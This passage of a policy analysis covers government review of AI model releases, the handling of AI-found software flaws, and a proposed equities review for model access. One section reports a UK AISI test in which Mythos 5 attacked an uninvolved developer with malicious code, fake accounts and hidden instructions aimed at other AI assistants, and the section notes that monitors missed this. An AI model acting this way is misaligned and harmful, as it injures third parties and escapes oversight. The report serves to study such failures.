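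It is hard to say whether the release of GPT-5.6 was subject to licensing. OpenAI's cooperation with the government was formally voluntary. One argument for calling it licensing is that officials did not need to threaten OpenAI, because the company had just seen what Commerce could do to Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension of Anthropic's models would affect the industry's compliance with the voluntary program. A company deciding whether to refuse a government request would also have to take that suspension into account.

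But developers have their own reasons to cooperate. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber before the order, and both had already agreed to let the government test their models. Government testers may notice dangers that a company missed, and a company that has worked with them is in a better position if something later goes wrong. OpenAI's agreement is therefore weak evidence of coercion.

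None of the releases described here came after the developer had turned down a request. Such a release would be better evidence of whether the administration's description or Conner's is accurate. The administration's would be accurate if nothing happened to the developer, and Conner's would be if Commerce then sent the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received.

The government has shown that it can stop a release, but it has not shown that it uses this power consistently, so the word "system" is harder to defend than "licensing". A licensing system applies the same rule to everyone who does the same thing. In June, Commerce shut down one company's models over behavior that Anthropic found in several other models, and the framework excludes open-weight models regardless of capability.

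This inconsistency makes political favoritism hard to rule out. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee supporting Trump, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million. Nothing in the public record links these donations to the treatment of GPT-5.6. But Anthropic received an order while it was in a public dispute with the administration, whereas OpenAI received a request. The government has published no criteria that would explain the difference.

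Under a formal license, a developer would at least know the test, the deadline and the reasons for a refusal, and it could appeal. In June, Anthropic bore the main burden of licensing without these protections. It has since asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and for a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases. Equal rules would also suit Anthropic commercially, since it is the only developer to have faced a recall so far.

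The administration objects to formal rules because it thinks they would slow American companies, and the order's opening section promises not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Stamos shares some of that concern. He told Hendrix that secret testing by the NSA would hold back American developers while Chinese ones released what they liked, and that rules for the underlying models would not achieve much once open-weight models caught up. But he wanted any rules to be written down, because an unwritten rule can slow a company more than a strict written one. In June, Anthropic could not plan a fix for Fable 5 until it found out what the government wanted.

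## What happens to the flaws that AI models find

Deciding who gets a model does not settle what happens to the flaws those people find with it. The best public figures come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. By late May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of fewer than 100 patches.

### From findings to patches

Over a few months, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, which rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of those.

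| Stage on May 22, 2026 | High or critical flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports a flaw | 6,202 | |
| People check it | 1,752 | 28% of those reported by the model |
| They find that it is real | 1,587 | 91% of those checked |
| They agree that it is high or critical | 1,094 | 62% of those checked |
| Anthropic tells the maintainers | 530 | |
| The maintainers patch it | 75 | 14% of those they were told about |

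The 530 include about 175 that only the model had rated, because some maintainers asked for its reports without human review. If the 62 percent held for all 6,202, the scans would have found nearly 3,900 severe flaws. That projection may be too high, because Anthropic said in April that it sent the findings that looked most severe to reviewers first. The Hacker News (2026) reported 97 patches and 88 public advisories for flaws of every severity.

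The low number of patches made some people suspicious. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were still within the 90 days it gives maintainers, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many were overloaded, including some who had asked it to slow down.

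Anthropic's reported average of two weeks to patch a severe flaw looks odd given that 455 of the 530 were still open. Both figures can be true if Anthropic had sent most of the reports very recently, or if the average covers only flaws already patched and so leaves out those taking longer. Anthropic did not publish the dates that would settle this.

Companies that scan their own code patch flaws faster than open-source projects do. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could change the code themselves, whereas someone who finds a flaw in open-source software usually has to wait for a volunteer to fix it.

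### The load on the review board

The VEP did not review Glasswing's findings, because a company had found the flaws and was reporting them to the people who could fix them. But if an agency ran a similar search, it might find far more flaws than the US government now discloses. Anthropic reported 530 flaws, nearly 14 times the 39 that the government disclosed in fiscal 2023. Disclosing all 1,094 confirmed flaws at the 2023 pace would take 28 years.

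Suppose an agency submitted 1,094 flaws in a year. Under the charter, only disputed cases need to go to the board's monthly meeting. The government has never published the share of recommendations that other agencies dispute. If they disputed 5 percent, the board would have four or five cases a meeting, which it could probably manage. If they disputed 30 percent, it would have 27 cases a meeting.

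The earlier steps would be harder to manage. Every agency would receive more than four new cases each working day and have five business days to answer each one. The NSA has the staff for that, but the Treasury and Commerce departments might not. An agency that couldn't keep up would probably object less often, so the submitting agency would get its way more often without any change in the rules.

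Disclosing more flaws would not necessarily get them fixed either. Glasswing's maintainers had too few people to write patches, which is the problem Mailyn Fidler expected from bulk reports. The charter already requires agencies to consider whether a vendor would produce a working patch, but they judge each flaw separately. A maintainer who could fix any one of 40 flaws this month may be unable to fix them all.

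### How long a secret would last

AI search could also shorten the time during which only one government knows about a flaw. Nobody has measured the yearly rediscovery rate since models became this capable, so the table uses the formula for rediscovery over several years with three assumed rates. For comparison, the first row uses the rate implied by the average life of RAND's private exploits.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Within 6 months | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
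|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% (RAND data, 2002–2016) | 7% | 14% | 25% | 52% |
| 30% (assumed) | 16% | 30% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% (assumed) | 29% | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 80% (assumed) | 55% | 80% | 96% | Over 99% |

If others found 50 percent of the remaining flaws each year, they would find three-quarters within the two years that Aitel and Tait thought an agency needs to make full use of a flaw. The charter's yearly review would also come too late for many flaws. At a rate of 80 percent, four out of five would no longer be secret when the board reconsidered them.

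The rate may not rise that far. Defenders with the same models will patch many of the flaws that are easy to find, and the remaining ones may be harder to find. If software contains far more flaws than anyone has reported, two separate searches could also find mostly different ones. The rate will probably vary more between products than it used to. Many companies now scan Linux and Firefox, but few defenders have reason to scan the control software in a foreign air defense system.

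A higher rate of rediscovery weakens the case for keeping flaws in popular software secret, and so does being able to find new ones more easily. An agency that can find a replacement in days loses less by disclosing a flaw than one that spent a year looking for it.

### Healey and Daniel's case for changing the process

In their September article, Healey and Daniel argued that the United States needs a different process for deciding which flaws to keep for offensive operations, because far more flaws will soon be found. They also pointed out that the NSA's hackers had considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor. A new process therefore need not assume that the NSA will always argue for secrecy.

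Healey (2026) had given a related reason for concern in July, in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*. He expected that AI might bring back a time when flaws in widely used software, rather than stealthy intrusions, caused most incidents. In January 2003, for example, a worm called SQL Slammer disrupted the internet worldwide, and the investment bank where he worked cut itself off for a week while it patched. If he is right, the charter's questions about how widely people use a product should count for more than they do now.

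The security company Rapid7 called for an update to the VEP, more investment in the public catalogs of flaws, and standard reports from AI developers on what their models can do. A paper that Schneier (2026) shared in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* argues that disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort that includes vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency responders.

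An expiry date on decisions to keep a flaw would fit the new conditions. Today such a decision stands until the board changes it. If the permission instead lapsed after six months unless the members voted to renew it, an overloaded board would disclose flaws by default. Aitel and Tait's objection would then be stronger, since an agency would hesitate to build an operation on a flaw it might lose in six months, although at the higher rates in the table it might lose the flaw anyway.

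### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The government's main response so far to the large number of flaws that AI models find is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House set up under Executive Order 14409. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) run it with AI developers and infrastructure operators. Participation is voluntary.

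According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a finding goes through several steps:

1. A participant submits a flaw that an AI model has found.
2. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and removes duplicates.
3. It reports the flaw to the vendor through VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure.
4. It helps decide which flaws need fixing first and gets information about the fixes to vendors, operators and federal agencies.

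Gold Eagle is also meant to coordinate who scans what, so that several companies don't spend money searching the same code. People who find flaws in the traditional way still use VINCE directly, and victims of an attack report it through other channels.

Removing duplicates would spare a maintainer from reading five reports of one flaw. When two companies submit the same flaw, the clearinghouse also learns that they found it independently and how much time separated the discoveries. It could publish a yearly rediscovery rate without revealing any flaw, giving the VEP's members a current figure to replace the assumptions in the table.

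*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, though they thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Glasswing's figures support both opinions. Checking and sorting flaws were two of the slow steps there, and a clearinghouse can help with those, but it can't write patches for overworked volunteers. In August, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization", which means accepting that some flaws will stay unpatched.

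Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Wiley advised companies that were unsure of their protection to look for it in the program's contract terms.

The Defense Department's role raises an equities question, because the department includes the NSA and Cyber Command. If its staff see a report before the vendor does, they learn of a working zero-day without having to find it themselves. The Wiley alert describes no rule against using such a flaw before the patch comes out. If there is no such rule, a company might prefer to report flaws directly to the vendor, especially if it has foreign customers.

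### Which finds the review covers

The VEP covers only flaws the government knows about, so the board may see only some of the flaws that a given model finds.

| Case | Does the VEP apply? |
|---|---|
| A company's model finds a flaw, and the company tells the vendor | No. The flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor knows of it |
| The company tells the government before the vendor | On the charter's definitions, it appears to, unless an agreement restricts the flaw |
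| The NSA finds a flaw with a company's model | Yes, unless the exception for sensitive operations applies |
| A contractor uses a flaw for an agency without revealing it | No, if the agency never learns what the flaw is |
| An ally or a company shares a flaw under an agreement that restricts it | No, but the agency has to report it to the board's chair |

Sending every Gold Eagle report to the board would make little sense, because participants submit flaws to get them fixed and a review would delay the fixes. A simple rule would be to pass such reports on without review and forbid agencies to use them in the meantime.

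Little is public about how the NSA uses Mythos or similar models. The agency wants access to every model, and the June presidential memorandum covers giving its staff the most advanced ones, but neither fact shows what the agency does with the flaws it finds.

Even if the NSA follows the charter strictly, it may have some freedom to decide when it "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, which starts the process. The charter does not specify whether an unread report counts as knowledge, and a model can produce thousands of reports before anyone reads them. About 9 percent of the Glasswing findings that people checked were false, so an agency would have good reason to confirm a report before submitting it. But it could also leave thousands of reports unchecked and look through them whenever it needed a way into a particular system.

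Contractors could become a larger gap in equities review. In August 2026 a presidential memorandum addressed private participation in cyber operations. If a company breaks into a foreign network for the government using a flaw its own model found, and hands over only the stolen data, the agency has no flaw to submit for review. The FBI was in the same position with the San Bernardino iPhone, but it had to find a firm that already owned a suitable tool, whereas a contractor with a strong model could build one on request.

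### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI models have also found weaknesses that no vendor can patch. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so every system that relies on the affected methods has to switch to different ones. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

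They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping to develop such attacks.

Anthropic had been more open when less was at stake. In July, it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

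The public first learned of the new weaknesses from the government. On December 2, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI said the new standards do not share the weaknesses, and they brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

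This resembles one of the charter's options between disclosure and secrecy, in which the government gives advice without revealing the flaw. Publishing an attack could put every system that hadn't switched algorithms at risk, and switching takes much longer than installing a patch. But operators who don't know which algorithms are affected can't tell which systems to change first. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described a confusing disclosure that left room for increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

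The advice also gave clues to anyone looking for the weakness. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several attempts to work it out. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. He may be wrong, but a foreign intelligence service can read the same guidance.

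Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, worried that panic would lead to rushed upgrades that take down important systems. He wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak. He also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

He also asked whether the NSA already knew. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, and the NSA employs many mathematicians. Nobody without access to classified information can answer his question. If the agency had found one of the weaknesses before February 16, 2010, the VEP would not have required it to submit the discovery. It is also unclear whether the board considered the companies' findings. In their statement, the companies mention consultation with the government but don't name an agency or procedure.

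The companies found weaknesses separately, so it is risky to assume that nobody else will find them. The companies did not say whether they had found the same ones. If they had, one company rediscovered what another had already found, perhaps within months. They also wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and opposed slowing legitimate research.

On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering broad restrictions on cryptography research with AI. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, researchers doing sensitive work would need security clearances, commercial users would face limits, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had paused such research in October and Google in November, both at the agency's request. On December 8, the NSA disputed reports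 that it had asked companies to pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

The NSA would learn of a weakness from a first look, and the charter would normally require it to tell the other agencies. If its agreement with the company restricted the finding, the exception for such agreements could apply. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, might then learn only that the NSA had added one exception to its list.

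## How a model release differs from a zero-day decision

In the VEP, officials weigh the value of keeping a flaw secret against the harm of leaving it unpatched. Only part of this reasoning applies to AI models, because releasing a model has different effects from disclosing a flaw.

### What changes when the case is a model

When the NSA tells a manufacturer about a flaw in its router, the agency gives up the use of that flaw. But it can keep using Mythos 5 after a water utility gets access, and it loses only the flaws that the utility and other defenders find and report. The intelligence agencies therefore have less to lose from sharing a model than from disclosing a flaw they are using.

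Disclosing a flaw also informs the vendor, the one company that can write the patch, whereas a public release gives the model to attackers as well as defenders. So the charter's default in favor of disclosure is a poor argument for releasing a model to everyone. Giving the model to people who maintain important software, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, is closer to telling a vendor about a flaw.

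| | Zero-day | Model with hacking skills |
|---|---|---|
| What officials judge | One defect in known software | A tool that can find defects nobody has seen yet |
| Who owns it | Usually the agency that found or bought it | A company that wants to sell it |
| Possible decisions | Disclose or keep, with a few options in between | Any mix of users, capabilities, dates and conditions |
| What officials can reverse | A decision to keep the flaw, but not a disclosure | Access to a hosted model, but not the publication of its weights |
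| What civilians lose by delay | Protection from one flaw | Protection from many flaws, and the model's ordinary uses |
| How well officials can predict the effect | Fairly well for the flaw, less well for who else will find it | Poorly |

Officials are likely to vote differently on a model because their agencies don't own it. An agency that discloses a flaw it holds loses a source of intelligence, whereas delaying a model mostly hurts the developer and its customers. The public would also blame officials more readily for an attack that used a newly released model than for a break-in that a delayed model might have prevented. Critics of the VEP worry that agencies keep flaws secret for too long, and the same agencies would probably restrict access to models for too long.

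Delaying a model's release also deprives people of more than delaying disclosure of a zero-day does. A hospital gains only a patch from disclosure of a zero-day in its router, but it could use a frontier model for programming and office work as well as security. A filtered public version such as Fable 5 preserves most of the non-security uses, so the restrictions mainly hurt defenders who need the blocked skills and people whose harmless requests the filters stop.

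Commerce's June order showed that a developer can shut off a hosted model within hours, although users keep any exploits they have already written. For both model releases and zero-days, the cautious choice is easier to reverse. Officials can disclose a flaw or admit more users later, but they cannot take back a disclosure or recall published weights. Waiting is still risky, because attackers may break into a hospital's network in the meantime.

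Predicting what a model will do is harder than judging a flaw in a router. AISI found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model that fails a test under a low limit may succeed for an attacker who allows it more computing. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may be too high.

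### A model can attack the wrong target

Unlike a stored zero-day, a model that works for hours without supervision can attack a third party even when its user gave it a legitimate task.

In a test run by AISI, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable 5. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the task that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems on July 28, 2026, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

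In the worst case, the model sent malicious code to the software project of a developer uninvolved in the test. It created several fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting the code, and it tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

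*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) examines why the model ignored the limits of its task. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the attack with a simulated internet. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

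Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding, on poor evidence, that the developer was part of the simulation. A common reason was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but their evidence for this is indirect.

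Eight models were also run through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and each of the others in 8 percent or fewer. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually described its tool results as fake. Mythos 5.1, a later version, tried in only 0.3 percent of runs, but newer Anthropic models also recognized more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

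AISI said its test conditions did not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5. But the vetted organizations in Glasswing also receive the model without Fable 5's filters. Vetting can show that a security company's staff mean no harm, but not that the model will stay within the task they give it. The risk also grows with use. If a model attacked an outsider once in 10,000 tasks, and 1,000 organizations each ran 100 tasks a day, there would be about ten attacks a day.

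An access decision therefore has to consider whether users would notice such an attack and stop it. The VEP's criteria don't need to cover this for a stored flaw. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in several incidents of this kind was a lack of monitoring. Some of these incidents were more excusable than AISI's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to real systems four times after testers had told them they were offline.

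Monitoring can also fail. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in one of those four cases, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A user who checks only the model's explanations could miss such actions for the same reason, so monitoring has to cover which systems the model contacts as well.

### Rival models take the place of rediscovery

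A secret flaw loses its value when someone else finds it. Restricting a model likewise loses its value once attackers can use another model with the same skills. Other people may never find a particular flaw, and often nobody notices when they do, whereas rival models arrive within months and their developers usually advertise them. A rival model also lets its users find many flaws at once.

GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview, but it gave attackers little because OpenAI filtered hacking requests. The defenders' head start ends when attackers can use an equivalent model without effective filters. The most predictable way for that to happen is the release of an open-weight model, because its users can remove the safeguards.

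Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. Epoch AI, a research group, averaged the gap on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks the two kinds of model can finish, and *How far behind are open models?* pooled results from 17 tests. Of the measurements in the table, only AISI's covers hacking alone.

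| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026 | General capability | 64 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo on December 1, 2026 | General capability | 175 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Various capabilities | 4–6 months |
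| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Various capabilities | 8–10 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |

The longer lag on private tests may be more realistic, because developers can train their models on public test questions. Raschka's method can also understate a head start because it counts from the closed model's public release, and vetted defenders may have had the same skills earlier. On the other hand, a lab may have a strong private model that nobody outside has measured.

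A model can also be further behind in hacking than in general capability. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out. AISI and CAISI then tested it on AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. NIST reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 was about level with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6, which had averaged 16. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

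The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training one model on another's output, may explain the gap. If so, filters that keep exploits out of American models' answers could also slow open-weight rivals trained on those answers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than the company's previous model, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit that skill. Removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

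Someone with the weights might also restore the missing skill by further training. AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked but was "not necessarily durable" against further training. Nobody has shown whether the same is true for hacking skills. The model's size is a more practical obstacle for amateurs. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the three-trillion-parameter class, which is far too large for a home computer, although an attacker could rent the hardware.

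Open models' lag behind closed models may shrink. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that forecast is doubtful because open developers learn partly by copying closed models and would have less to copy as they caught up.

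### What attackers already use

Anthropic's June comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models showed that attackers can do some jobs without the best model. By October, an open-weight model could also turn patches into attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, built working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

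The length of the head start therefore depends on the skill. It is close to zero for finding simple flaws, months for turning a patch into an exploit, and probably longer for taking over a whole network.

On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

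Resale of access weakens the case for vetting, since a developer that approves a customer may not know who ends up using the account. But the NCSC's evidence does not show that attackers had the skills developers restrict. If they could easily have built new exploits for hardened systems, the NCSC would probably have seen some novel attacks, though it may have missed them because the best attacks are the hardest to detect.

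### A rule for when to widen access

A simple rule is to restrict a model for as long as the head start prevents more harm than the restriction causes to excluded defenders and other users. Officials or developers can apply this rule month by month because they can widen access at any time.

Suppose a developer has given a new model to 200 vetted organizations and has to decide when to offer its hacking skills to everyone. All of the following numbers are invented:

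- With the model, attackers would do an extra $90 million of damage in the first month. The figure falls by $10 million each month as the vetted organizations repair widely used software.
- Excluded defenders lose $30 million a month in break-ins that the model would have helped them prevent.
- Other users lose $15 million a month because filters block some of their work.

In the first month, restricting access avoids $90 million of harm and costs $45 million. In the fifth month it avoids $50 million, still slightly more than it costs. In the sixth month it avoids only $40 million, so the developer should widen access after five months. If an open-weight model with the same skills arrives before then, the restriction no longer avoids harm and should end at once.

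| | Three-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by restricting for the whole lag | $240 million | $450 million |
| Cost of restricting for the whole lag | $135 million | $540 million |
| Net result | Gain of $105 million | Loss of $90 million |
| Best time to widen access | When the rival arrives | After five months |
| Net result at the best time | Gain of $105 million | Gain of $125 million |

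Restricting the model until rivals catch up works well with the three-month lag. With the twelve-month lag, it does more harm than releasing the model on the first day, because most of the benefit of restriction comes early and the harm continues every month.

The next table changes one estimate at a time and shows how long the restriction should last.

| Changed estimate | Three-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
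|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 5 months |
| Half of the attackers' damage happens anyway | No restriction | No restriction |
| Restriction costs $15 million a month | 3 months | 8 months |
| Repairs do not reduce the damage | 3 months | 12 months |

Changing the estimated share of damage that restriction prevents could reverse the decision. If attackers could do half of the damage anyway, with resold accounts, ways around the filters or weaker models, restriction would prevent $45 million of damage in the first month, no more than it costs, and less after that. It would then have no net benefit, however long the lag. Nobody has published an estimate of this share for any real model.

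The last row of the table could mislead, because a restriction only postpones the damage if nobody repairs the flaws. Attackers with the rival model will find the same ones a year later. The slow patching of Glasswing's early reports means this could happen with open-source software. A developer in that position should fund repairs before it extends the restriction.

The example also leaves out attacks that the model starts by itself. These would add to the damage from a wide release, because more people would run the model, but some would also happen while access is restricted. The rule also doesn't specify who should bear the losses. A plan could produce an overall gain while a few small hospitals bear most of the losses.

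### The arguments for wide release and for restriction

Defenders excluded from restricted access have the best argument for wide early release. When a Glasswing member finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla publishes a fix, and someone with an open-weight model can turn that fix into an exploit for about $1,000. Organizations outside the program then face attacks on flaws the restricted model helped find, without a comparable tool to check their own systems. No developer could vet every clinic, town hall and volunteer maintainer before open-weight models catch up.

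The danger from attackers may also be smaller than it looks. After Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* judged that the alarm might be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3's weak results in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score in October makes that evidence less reassuring. A better argument for wide release is that the NCSC found ordinary precautions would stop nearly all the attacks it saw, and better-equipped defenders could take those precautions sooner.

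This argument depends on excluded organizations being able to use the model. Many lack the staff to install the patches they already receive. Early access would give them little protection, while attackers would benefit immediately.

The risk of a rare disaster is the best argument for restricting access. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. If a wide release added a 1 percent monthly chance of a similar attack, the expected loss would be $100 million a month, more than all the other harm in the example. One uncontrolled release could cause such an attack, and withdrawing the model afterward would not undo the damage. An unnecessary restriction wastes a few months, and the developer can lift it in a day.

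A short restriction can also allow time to learn how a model behaves. AISI discovered Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders seven weeks after the launch, when only a small group had the version without filters. Even a developer that intends to publish its weights can allow some time, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

A small chance of disaster could justify restricting almost any capable model indefinitely, so officials would need evidence that the restriction lowers that chance. The evidence is stronger for some skills than for others. Many models can already find simple flaws, so restricting that skill would barely hinder attackers but would take a lot of help away from small defenders. Far fewer models can build complete exploits for hardened software or take over a network without help. A developer can release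 the first skill widely and hold back the others for a time. An agency that discloses a zero-day to the vendor has no similar option, because the patch that protects defenders also shows attackers where the flaw was.

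## How an equities review of model access could be run

Nobody appears to have published a complete plan for reviewing access to AI models the way the VEP reviews flaws. The closest is a US Senate bill from Mark Warner of Virginia, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, the Commerce Secretary, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would choose members, and outside experts, including some from AI developers, would join them. The board would develop tests for dangerous capabilities but would not decide who gets to use a model.

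In the spring, Dean Ball linked the VEP to Claude Mythos in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*. He pointed out that the model might help a company like Microsoft find flaws that the US government has kept secret. An agency with a say in Microsoft's access could therefore be protecting its own zero-days.

The proposal published by Aspen Digital asks for shared rules but has no way to settle a dispute between agencies. The 2017 charter does. A review assembled from the charter and the proposals of 2026 could have these parts:

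| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model's hacking skills exceed those of the best open-weight model |
| Evidence | The developer submits its case for release, its test results and a plan for each group of applicants |
| Testing | A research center outside the NSA tests the model |
| Members | The VEP's ten departments and agencies, plus Health and Human Services |
| Chair | The National Cyber Director, whose office also keeps the records |
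| Criteria | Published questions about defense, misuse, control, intelligence, commerce and foreign relations |
| Outcomes | For each group: full access, access limited to its own systems, results without access, or a wait |
| Deadline | 30 days, including any appeal |
| Appeal | To the National Security Council's committees, by an agency, the developer or an applicant |
| New review | Every 60 days, or within three business days of important new evidence |
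| Public report | A notice for each model, and yearly totals that include refusals |

Suppose an American developer has trained a model called Heron. It plans to sell the public a version with filters on hacking requests. Three applicants want the full hacking skills: a network of 40 hospitals, the cyber agency of an allied government, and a contractor that breaks into foreign networks for US agencies. The case is fictional, and its calendar would look like this:

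| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer submits Heron, and the secretariat notifies the members |
| 2–10 | The research center tests the model |
| 11 | The agencies and the developer receive the results |
| 14 | They state their positions, and applicants nobody objects to can start |
| 15–18 | Experts look for a compromise on the others |
| 19 | The board votes |
| 21 | The board gives its reasons in writing |
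| 24 | Last day to appeal |
| 29 | Ruling on any appeal |
| 30 | The decision takes effect |
| 60 | The secretariat publishes a notice, and the board reviews any remaining limits |

### Before day 1: whether to submit Heron

Ball proposed that the world's best open-weight model should set the minimum for the government's threshold. Restricting access to a capability protects nobody if anyone can download a model that has it. The minimum would rise often. ExploitBench tests whether models can build exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The previous best open-weight model had scored 24 percent. A closed model that scored 28 percent would have needed a review before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, but not afterwards.

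Ball would test each model without safeguards, then with the safeguards built into the model, then with the outer filters as well, and average the scores. But the board needs the separate scores, because different decisions depend on different ones. The score without safeguards matters for the hospital network, which would use Heron without filters, while the score with every safeguard matters for the public version.

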